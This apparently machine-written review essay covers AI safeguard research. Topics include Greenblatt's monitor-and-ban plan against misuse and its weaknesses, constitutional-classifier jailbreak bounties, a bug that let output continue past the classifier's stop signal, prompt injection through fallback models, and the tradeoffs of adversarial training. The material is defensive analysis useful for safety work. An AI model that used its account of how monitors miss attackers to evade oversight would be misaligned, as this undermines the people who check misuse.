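Ryan Greenblatt agreed with most of this but thought companies could prevent catastrophic misuse without making their models much more robust. He set out his plan in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. For biological weapons, it works roughly as follows:

1. The company removes dangerous biology from the main model's training data.
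2. It offers a separate biology model to people who need one, at a higher price and after checking their identity, for example by passport.
3. Several different monitoring models look for dangerous requests and for attempts to get past the safeguards.
4. Human experts review the exchanges that the monitors rate as most suspicious.
5. The company permanently bans anyone it catches and refers suspected terrorists to the FBI.

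An attacker normally gets to try many approaches and learn from each failure. Under this plan, a failed attempt can lead to a ban or a police investigation, and identity checks make it hard to open another account. The attacker would have to fool both the biology model and the monitors without much practice against either.

Greenblatt argued that the monitors needn't be very accurate, because making a biological weapon would take a lot of advice. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 dangerous queries, and the monitors catch each one with a probability of 5%. The chance of catching the attacker at least once is

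1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The monitors can achieve this while sending only 0.1% of queries to human reviewers, in Greenblatt's example.

O'Gara replied that the plan still relied on automated monitors, so making them more robust would make it cheaper or more effective. To show how much money monitors save, he estimated the cost of having people read everything. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber, who paid $20 a month, might send 300 queries in that time. At 15 seconds each, reading them would take an hour and a quarter, which costs $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour. For a service the size of Google Search, with about 3 trillion queries a year, human review at one cent per query would cost $30 billion a year. O'Gara estimated that this would eliminate about two-thirds of the profit from search.

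Greenblatt's plan avoids most of this cost. Reviewing 0.1% of the search queries would cost $30 million at O'Gara's price. Expert review would cost more, but even at $8 per query, checking 0.1% of a subscriber's 300 monthly queries would cost about $2.40. The saving depends on monitors ranking dangerous queries among the most suspicious 0.1% often enough, even when attackers try to evade them.

O'Gara accepted that the required accuracy was probably within reach. He thought Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, would likely meet it. But he worried that attacks would improve, especially against models that accept images, and pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested the whole system.

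The 99.4% figure depends heavily on the number of queries. The chance of catching an attacker falls to 79% if they need only 30 queries, and to 40% if they need only 10. Greenblatt recognised that a model might help a terrorist with just a few very good answers. He doubted that so few answers would help much with biological weapons, but said this could be an important point of disagreement.

The calculation also assumes that each query has an independent chance of being detected. If 20% of attackers found an approach that the monitors always missed, at least 20% would get through, however many queries they sent. Greenblatt's plan is meant to prevent this by using varied monitors, some of which see only part of an exchange, and by keeping attackers from practising. He also wanted expert teams to test whether they could complete about 50 dangerous queries without a very high chance of being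 caught.

Even a small chance of missing each attacker adds up if many people try. With 200 independent attackers, there is about a 70% chance that at least one completes all 100 queries unnoticed. Greenblatt suggested that if more than three investigations into suspected weapons projects were open at once, the company should either close the biology service or make the monitoring much more reliable. This works only if the company catches several attackers before one succeeds.

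Thousands of people already hack for a living, and Greenblatt expected AI to do harm mainly by making their work cheaper. A company might therefore keep damage from cybercrime below $100 million by letting no more than 100,000 criminal queries through, many more than it could tolerate for biological weapons. However, it probably couldn't remove hacking skills from its main model or check every user's identity, so bans would be less effective.

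These positions are fairly compatible. Greenblatt said that more robust models and monitors would help considerably, and O'Gara welcomed bans and human review. They disagreed mainly about how much extra robustness companies would need. Greenblatt noted that a misuse disaster would threaten an AI company's commercial success, which gives companies their own reason to pay for prevention. Neither O'Gara's argument nor Greenblatt's plan helps much with models that anyone can download.

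### How far developers have hardened safeguards

Adaptive attacks, which researchers design to beat a particular defence, have defeated many published defences. A developer's claim that its safeguards work is therefore weak evidence unless skilled people have tried hard to break them. The number of harmless requests the safeguards block also matters, because a chatbot could resist every attack by refusing every request.

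In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described a defence that Anthropic built around its Claude models. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allowed explanations of school chemistry and forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. The team used language models to generate many harmless and harmful examples from this list, then trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through.

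The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. An estimated 183 actively took part, spending roughly 4,700 hours in total. Nobody submitted an approach that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for customer use.

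The team measured the classifiers' contribution on a sample of prompts from the exercise. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model that relied only on trained refusals. Adding the classifier for requests reduced the success rate to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

For a later version, the team used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and different thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) then redesigned the system. The first check takes very little compute and uses numbers the chatbot already produces internally as it writes. If the result looks suspicious, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier examines the answer together with the request.

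| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% | Higher than the next version | No universal jailbreak in roughly 4,700 hours |
| Later 2025 version, for chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% on top of running the chatbot | Blocked 95% of unfamiliar automated jailbreaks, against 14% without classifiers |
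| 2026 version | 0.05% | 3.5% of the previous generation's extra cost | One serious weakness in about 1,700 hours |

The attack results come from different tests, so they don't show how much each version improved on the last. The fall in cost is much clearer. The previous generation added about 24% to the cost of running a chatbot, while the 2026 version adds less than 1%.

Refusal rates also depend on how much the safeguards cover. When Sharma and colleagues applied the later method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, it refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student might find the chatbot much more frustrating than you would expect from the overall rate.

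The evidence that the 2026 version is more robust is encouraging but limited. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the previous generation and one in 198,000 queries to the 2026 version. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding no more than one would be about 12%. This calculation treats queries as independent and equally skilful, which they aren't.

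Results also depend on who does the testing, and a large total of hours from ordinary participants is a poor guide to how long an expert team would need. Cunningham and colleagues reported that no participant in their bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system. Experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Similarly, participants in a public bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and found none. Anthropic acknowledged when it released the model that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one during a brief initial test.

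Faults can also lie outside the classifier. During the 2025 exercise, one person seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let the chatbot continue for up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier's stop signal. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers should test the whole system, not just the classifier.

This research is hard to classify by its commercial value alone. Cutting refusals from 44% to well under 1% made the defence both much easier to sell and practical to use. A safeguard probably won't be deployed, and so won't protect anyone, if it costs too much or annoys too many customers.

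### Safeguards as a condition of release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a powerful model called Claude Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations but withheld it from the public, largely because attackers could have used its hacking skills. The company said it hoped to release similar models more widely once it had strong enough safeguards. In June, it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public, and its classifiers passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

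Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as possible, even if that meant blocking too much. The company estimated that fewer than 5% of sessions included a request that went to Opus 4.8. Its head of product management, Diane Penn, acknowledged that some of these requests would be harmless. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* that the company argued only this much caution could justify a wider release at that stage.

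Anthropic kept the same arrangement for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards, and says that only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly. Because the new model was better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, though it also reduced false alarms. Fable 5.1 can look for weaknesses in source code, but requests to exploit them still go to Opus 4.8.

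The two versions give an unusually direct measure of how much safeguards reduce ordinary performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) pointed out that the tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not hacking, so the points were lost to false alarms. Anthropic attributed the gap to an earlier, less precise set of cyber safeguards. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

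Whether this counts as a loss of general capabilities depends on what one tests. The underlying model is equally capable in both versions, but Fable's customers get a less capable product. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent evaluators of the earlier Fable 5 tried to measure the model alone, while others included refusals and answers from Opus 4.8.

The safeguards also affected prompt injection. In one test of Fable 5.1 against a strong attacker, the classifiers sent 64% of requests to weaker models. Attacks succeeded only against those models, and never in the 2,826 cases where Fable 5.1 answered directly. paddo concluded that the safeguard had become the weakest part of the product. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifiers may have left Fable 5.1 with the easier cases. But a safeguard against misuse can evidently expose users to prompt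 injection, so developers need to test the combined system against both.

These releases revive the objection that safety work speeds deployment. Anthropic says it withheld a model until the safeguards were good enough, then released it as quickly as it could. This is close to Critch's assumption that companies release models once they meet a fixed standard. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi made a related point in the company's defence, that customers who complained about the filters were comparing Fable with an unrestricted Mythos, when the practical alternative was to keep using Opus.

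For customers, that makes Fable an improvement. For someone worried about misuse, the same comparison means that safeguards gave the public a more powerful model than it would otherwise have had. Suppose that releasing a model without safeguards would cause an expected harm H from misuse, that safeguards would leave a fraction s of it, and that the company would have released the model without them with probability p. If it certainly releases the model once the safeguards are ready, the research changes the expected harm from

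pH to sH

The research therefore reduces misuse only if s is less than p. If safeguards leave 10% of the harm (s = 0.1) and there was a 50% chance of release without them (p = 0.5), expected harm falls by 80%. If that chance was only 5%, expected harm doubles.

Nobody knows either number. A classifier that blocks 95% of attempts doesn't necessarily prevent 95% of the harm, because attackers can try again, so bans and human review matter too. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview suggests that p was fairly low for that company over a few months. It would be higher for a company less willing to wait, or over a longer period in which competitors might release something similar. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of wider access, such as finding and fixing security flaws.

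Safeguards against misuse do little about other dangers that an earlier release may bring, including the accidents between organisations that worry Critch. So work on a better jailbreak filter can be safety research in aim and direct effect and still increase some risks through the release it permits. The balance looks best where the company would soon have released the model anyway, and worst where the filter is the public's only protection from a dangerous model.

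## What adversarial training costs in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training has usually made image models worse at labelling ordinary photographs. It changes the model itself, whereas a filter against jailbreaks can leave the chatbot behind it unchanged. If robustness reduces accuracy, work on it is harder to dismiss as capabilities research, but companies also have a reason to do without it.

### How the training works

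Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower its average loss. Adversarial training lowers the adversarial loss, which assumes the worst allowed change to each input:

min over θ of E[max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], with the maximum taken over δ in Δ

Researchers call this a min-max problem, because the attacker chooses δ to raise the loss while the developer chooses θ to lower it. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, approximated it with a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). They worked partly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker could change each by up to 8. For each training photograph, their program did the following:

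1. It added a small random change within the limit.
2. It calculated how changing each pixel would affect the loss.
3. It moved every pixel 2 units in the direction that raised the loss.
4. It pulled back any pixel that was now more than 8 units from its original value.
5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 until it had made seven moves.
6. It adjusted the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered photograph.

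An attack that makes seven small moves might miss a much more damaging change within the limit. To check, Mądry and colleagues attacked several test images from 100,000 random starting points each. The attacks produced many different altered images, but the losses were very similar. This suggests that other attacks of the same type wouldn't do much better, though a rare, much more damaging change is still possible.

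Training against a one-step attack takes less compute, but at this limit the resulting networks learned to handle that attack and still failed against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label, although they could learn the task under ordinary training. Robustness therefore required a larger network as well as training against a stronger attack.

Mądry and colleagues' large network labelled 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained version still labelled 45.8% correctly under a 20-step attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, later tested that version with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and measured its robust accuracy at 44.04%. An ordinarily trained model scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. Adversarial training therefore lowered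 clean accuracy by about 8 points and raised robust accuracy by 44 points. Four other defences on the leaderboard's 2020 version scored less than 2% under the same test.

Adversarial training also takes much more computation than ordinary training, because the program has to build an attack before each update. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. Once trained, the model takes no more computation to run than an ordinarily trained model of the same size.

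How much accuracy a model loses depends on the task and on the strength of the attacker. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, varied the attacker's limit on CIFAR-10, using a narrower network that scored 92.2% after ordinary training:

| Largest change to a pixel | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy at that limit |
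|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Mixing clean and attacked images in equal numbers didn't remove the tradeoff. At a limit of 8, it raised clean accuracy by about 5 points but lowered robust accuracy by about 4.

### When the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues also asked whether better training methods could prevent the loss of ordinary accuracy, and they devised a simple task in which no method can prevent it.

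Each example belongs to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p and is its opposite otherwise. It also has n weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature reveals almost nothing about the label, but with 10,000 of them and η = 0.03, the sign of their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. The strong feature alone is right only 95% of the time if p is 0.95.

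Suppose an attacker can change each feature by 2η, or 0.06 in this example. This is tiny compared with the natural variation in each weak feature, and far too small to reverse the strong one. But if the attacker shifts all the weak features by 2η towards the wrong label, they look exactly as they would for the opposite class.

Let a be a classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Then

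clean error = pa + (1 − p)b

After the attack, an example whose strong feature is right looks just like a clean example of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so it is right about the attacked example only when it would be wrong about the clean one, which happens with probability b. By the same reasoning, it is right with probability a about attacked examples whose strong feature is wrong. So

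robust accuracy = pb + (1 − p)a

If clean error is at most c, the classifier does best under attack by making all its mistakes where the strong feature is wrong. That gives a = 0 and b = c/(1 − p), so

robust accuracy ≤ c · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean examples can be at most 19% accurate under attack. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that ignores the weak features is 95% accurate on both clean and attacked examples, so lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% raises the limit on robust accuracy from 19% to 95%.

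More data wouldn't help here, because the limit applies to every possible classifier. But the result depends on how Tsipras and colleagues set up the task. The only feature the attacker can't reverse is sometimes wrong, and the attacker can shift all the others far enough to imitate the opposite class. If that feature were always right (p = 1), a classifier could use it alone and have perfect ordinary and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that no classifier for their task is both very accurate and robust, whereas researchers commonly assume that people are both when they look at photographs.

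### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a setting that developers can adjust. They split the errors a model makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that a model labels correctly but an attacker can push across the boundary between two classes. For example, a model with 90% clean accuracy and 54% robust accuracy has 10% clean error and 36% boundary error.

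Their training method, TRADES, penalises the two parts separately. Take a task with two classes, where Y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and the sign of f(X) is the model's answer. TRADES looks for the model that minimises

E[φ(f(X)Y) + max φ(f(X)f(X′)/λ)]

Here X′ is the attacker's altered version of X, and φ is a penalty that is large when the two factors inside it have opposite signs. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs, and the second penalises answers that change under attack. A smaller λ puts more weight on the second term.

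Too much weight on stability can make a model useless. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the correct label alternates between narrow stripes. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on clean inputs but is always wrong under attack. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it has better robust accuracy even though it has learned nothing. As λ approaches zero, which increases the weight on stability, TRADES tends towards this constant classifier.

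TRADES scored 84.92% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 53.08% under attack, according to RobustBench. Its clean accuracy was about 2 points lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' model, but its robust accuracy was about 9 points higher.

Developers can't count on such a favorable tradeoff. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained models while varying the weight placed on stability. On CIFAR-10, multiplying that weight by six lowered clean accuracy by half a point and raised robust accuracy by about 5 points. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the same change lowered clean accuracy by more than 3 points and raised robust accuracy by only about 2.

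### Are real photographs like the toy task?

Yang and colleagues argued that the conflict isn't inherent in image recognition. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the two classes overlap, so a small change can make an example of one look like the other. Yang and colleagues checked whether this happens in four standard image collections. For each image, they found the closest training image from a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel.

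In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differed by about 54 units in at least one pixel, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 8. The smallest gap in the other datasets was about three times the limit, after the researchers excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images.

They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class containing the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still gives the right answer. For the CIFAR-10 images, r is about 27.

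This is a good reply to the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these images, but it doesn't show how to achieve both. The classifier in the proof requires every image that could belong to each class, while a real one is trained on a limited sample. Two photographs of different cats may also differ by 54 units in some pixel, so a wide gap between classes doesn't mean that a new photograph of a cat will be close to those in the training data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured existing datasets, not all possible images.

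Pixel distance may also be a poor guide to what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of the altered images no longer matched their original labels. People no longer agreed, for example, that one picture of a horse showed a horse. A classifier that always kept the original label would score perfectly on the benchmark, even though some of its labels wouldn't match what people see.

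Yang and colleagues' experiments support their view that current training methods are partly to blame. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of its training images under attack but only 43.5% of new ones, so much of the problem was that its robustness didn't carry over to new images. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helped. On photographs of house numbers, adding it to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. This was still less accurate on clean images than ordinary training with dropout, which reached 96.7%.

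### More data and more computation

If models fail mainly on images they haven't seen, more training data should help. Yang and colleagues cite work by Ludwig Schmidt and others, who described a simple classification problem in which a model needs more examples to become robust than to become accurate.

The extra examples don't all need human labels. In robust self-training, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) discusses, developers first train an ordinary model and use it to label additional images. They then train a second model to match those labels on clean and attacked versions of the images. The second model thus learns from the accurate first model how to classify ordinary images while also learning to resist attacks. Yang and colleagues tested a version without additional images, and it didn't close the gap.

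RobustBench results suggest that extra data improves accuracy on both clean and attacked images. In 2020, the best model without extra data scored 85.29% on clean images and 57.14% under attack. The same architecture trained with extra data scored 91.10% and 65.87%. By 2023, researchers were generating their own training images. One leaderboard entry in *Initial Query*, a test prompt by Nicholas Carlini, was trained with 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set.

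| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best in 2020 without extra data | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Best in 2020 with extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best in 2023, with synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |

The clean accuracy gap between the first and last rows is only 1.5 points, but this understates how much accuracy is still lost to adversarial training. The last model is larger and was trained on far more data, which would probably have helped an ordinary model too. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, nearly 7 points above the 2023 model's.

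Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy less when the attacks are weaker. RobustBench has a separate ranking for attacks with a limit on the combined size of all the pixel changes. The best model in that ranking in 2020 scored 94.74% on clean images, almost exactly the same as the ordinary model, and 80.53% under attack.

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record accuracy under the main attack to 74%, using 300 million synthetic images. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By their estimation method, training the language model Llama 7B took only about 40 times as many, although modeling language requires learning far more than sorting small photographs into ten classes does.

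They also estimated how much further this approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, then fitted the loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain even if N and D grew without limit. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The formula implies that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality.

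That is also about how well people did on the attacked images. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many as their record model used. That would take 25,000 advanced chips about 3,000 years. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments and assumes no better methods, so the exact figure means little. Still, the estimate supports Hendrycks's 2022 judgement that nobody had found an economically feasible way to solve adversarial robustness by scaling up.

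### Does the cost carry over to language models?

These figures don't apply directly to chatbots. An image classifier has to keep every label correct under attack, so adversarial training affects everything it does. A chatbot's developers may want it to keep refusing only a small set of dangerous requests. Training it to do that should interfere less with its other abilities, provided it can tell those requests from harmless ones.

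Neither Redwood's injury filter nor the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how much adversarial training would reduce a language model's ordinary performance, because in both cases the developers added filters to a model without changing the model itself.

A proper test would compare two copies of the same language model, one with adversarial training and one without. It would need to measure ordinary task performance and refusals of harmless requests separately, because a model can keep all its abilities and still become less useful by refusing too often. If adversarial training made every round of a large model's training take nine times as much computation, as it does for image models, few companies could afford to use it throughout. Using it only in a short final stage would take much less computation.

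### What the cost implies

The ordinary model's score of 0.00% under attack is the strongest evidence that accuracy doesn't by itself bring robustness. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on their toy task, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, even though a classifier with 95% on both exists. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that attackers could fool the more accurate ones with smaller changes to the image. On the curve fitted to one set of results, the change needed was about two-thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%.

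The loss of clean accuracy also gives developers who care only about ordinary performance a reason to avoid adversarial training. This weakens Critch's worry about earlier release, at least for products that nobody attacks, but adversarial training can't improve safety if companies don't use it.

Yang and colleagues make this point about self-driving cars, which will meet far more ordinary street signs than altered ones. A designer who has to choose may prefer the model that reads ordinary signs better. We can estimate when that would be a mistake. Let q be the share of inputs that someone attacks, and suppose all errors are equally costly. Mądry and colleagues' model makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary one if

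44.04q > 7.64(1 − q)

Here 44.04 is its advantage on attacked inputs and 7.64 is its disadvantage on clean ones, both in percentage points. The condition holds only if attackers target more than about 15% of inputs. For the best 2023 model, the threshold is about 2% compared with the same ordinary model, or 9% compared with one that has perfect clean accuracy.

Few products face attacks that often, but errors under attack may be much worse than ordinary ones. If they are 100 times as bad, the threshold for Mądry and colleagues' model falls from 15% to about 0.17%. A malware detector could easily face attacks more often than that. The lost accuracy is a bigger obstacle where attacks mainly hurt outsiders, because the company bears the loss while other people get much of the benefit.

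## Robustness methods that improved ordinary performance

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs, but several related methods have raised it. These cases are the main evidence against a sharp separation between robustness research and capabilities research. The strength of that evidence depends on why researchers developed each method and whether it made models more resistant to attacks or only more accurate.

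### Robust models as a starting point

In transfer learning, developers take a model trained on a large dataset, such as ImageNet, and adapt it to a task with fewer examples. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained models on 12 such tasks, including recognising aircraft, flowers and food. One network scored 73.7% on ImageNet after ordinary training and 56.8% after adversarial training. But once adapted to CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained version scored 97.3% and the ordinary one 96.1%.

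The size of the benefit depended on how the models were adapted to new tasks. When only a simple classifier was trained on the unchanged network's internal features, the best robust models scored higher than standard models on all 12 tasks, by about 5 points on average. CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100 accounted for more than half of the total gain. When the whole network was retrained, the average gain was less than 1 point.

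One possible explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore details that people also ignore, which leaves it with more useful features. But too much of it can make the network ignore details that matter, such as small differences between aircraft. For ten of the tasks, the best models had trained against attacks about ten times smaller than those that worked best for the two CIFAR tasks, so they would probably fail against stronger attacks. The main comparisons measured ordinary accuracy, so they don't show whether the models stayed robust after adaptation.

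In this case, robustness research later helped performance, which is a problem for Hendrycks's use of ImageNet accuracy to measure general capabilities. Salman and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy often fails to predict performance on other tasks when models differ in robustness. Adversarial training can therefore lower ImageNet accuracy, and so appear to reduce general capabilities, while making the model more useful for other tasks.

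### Using attacks to raise accuracy

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used adversarial training specifically to improve performance, with a method they called AdvProp. They suspected that mixing clean and attacked images in training lowered accuracy partly because of batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread across a batch of images. The averages for attacked images are different from those of clean images, so statistics calculated from a mixture suit neither group.

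AdvProp therefore keeps two sets of averages. For each batch of training images, the program does the following:

1. It makes an attacked copy of each image.
2. It runs the clean images through the network with one set of averages and the attacked copies with the other.
3. It adds the two losses and adjusts the parameters that both groups share.

AdvProp keeps separate averages for attacked images during training, and developers discard them afterward. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading image model at the time, from 84.5% to 85.2%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but difficult photographs, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. Xie and colleagues didn't report accuracy under attack, so they demonstrated robustness gains only in unusual conditions.

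The separate averages weren't always essential, since EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.1% accuracy when trained on a mix of clean and attacked images without them. Xie and colleagues limited changes to 4 units per pixel, whereas the earlier studies that had reported accuracy losses allowed 16. But on ResNet-152, an older design, mixing lowered accuracy by 2 points while AdvProp raised it by 0.8. The effect of adversarial training on accuracy evidently depends on the network as well as on the attack.

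Training with AdvProp also takes much more compute. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp's accuracy dropped severely when researchers shortened training to use an ordinary amount of compute. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes other cases where adversarial examples helped, including in models that answer questions about pictures.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, applied a similar idea to language models and made clear that they were interested in its effect on performance, not security. A language model represents each word or part of a word as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. FreeLB makes a series of small changes to these numbers, each designed to raise the loss. The calculation that finds each change also shows, at almost no extra cost, how to adjust the model's parameters. The program averages those adjustments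 and applies them together. If X is the original set of embeddings and δₜ is the change at step t, training approximately solves

min over θ of E[(1/K) Σ max L(f_θ(X + δₜ), y)]

where K is the number of steps and each maximum covers only small changes. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, this raised the score of a model called BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. A stronger model, RoBERTa-large, gained only 0.3 points.

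FreeLB made models more stable when their embeddings changed slightly. On a test of grammatical judgement, the largest loss increase the researchers could cause fell by about three-quarters for a typical sentence. They argue that their attack is stronger than one that changes the text, because it can produce embeddings that match no real word. But the attack also has to stay close to the original embeddings, and rewording a sentence may change them much more, so the result isn't good evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

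### Does the gain need an attacker?

Random noise can work better than an attack. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, borrowed FreeLB's rule for the size of the changes but chose their direction at random. They did this during instruction tuning, in which a language model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. For a text of L tokens with d numbers in each embedding, they drew Ld random numbers between −1 and 1 and multiplied them by

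α/√(Ld)

The average square of such a random number is 1/3, so the overall size of the noise is about α/√3, however long the text is.

On one instruction dataset, NEFTune raised the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model from 29.8% to 64.7%. On three other datasets, it raised the share by 7 to 10 points. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. The answers also became much longer, which judges often like. When a similar model trained without NEFTune was asked for long, comprehensive answers, its score rose from 32% to 48%, compared with 62% for NEFTune. Length therefore probably explains some of the gain, but not all of it.

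In a direct comparison, a model scored 62.3% with ordinary tuning, 63.5% with FreeLB, which adds noise designed to fool the model, and 67.5% with NEFTune, which adds random noise. Jain and colleagues think the noise stops a model from copying the exact wording and format of its training examples. If so, the noise improved performance by disturbing training, and designing it to fool the model added little.

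NEFTune makes models more helpful, but there is no evidence that it strengthens safeguards. Jain and colleagues didn't rigorously test whether models still refused harmful requests, and they warned that further tuning may have weakened one chatbot's ability to avoid toxic answers.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks even more like adversarial training, but it changes the model's parameters instead of its inputs. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, looked for parameters w that minimise

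max L(w + ε), with the maximum taken over changes ε of size at most ρ

At each step, the program moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that most raises the loss. It computes the update that would lower the loss from there, then applies that update to the original parameters. This favours parameters that would still work well after small changes, and models with such parameters tend to do better on new data.

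Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) reduced ResNet-152's error rate on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%. Each training step takes about twice the usual computation, but training the ordinary model for longer didn't close the gap. When 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels were randomly changed, a model trained with SAM scored 93.4% on a clean test, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. Robustness to wrong labels is useful, but it doesn't show that the finished model can withstand an attack.

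Foret and colleagues trace the idea behind sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to research from the 1990s on why some models do better than others on new data. SAM is weak evidence that security research advances capabilities, because people who wanted better ordinary performance developed similar mathematics from a different line of research.

### Adding harder data

Some methods improve both robustness and ordinary performance by giving a model more varied examples. In domain randomisation, engineers train a robot in simulations and randomly vary conditions such as friction, lighting and the weight of objects. A robot that has practised with many levels of friction is less likely to drop a real cup than one that has practised with only one.

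A robot trained in simulation is of little use if it works only there, so its robustness to distribution shift is hard to separate from its competence at the task. Domain randomisation protects less well against an attacker, who can search for the worst combination of conditions instead of taking a random one.

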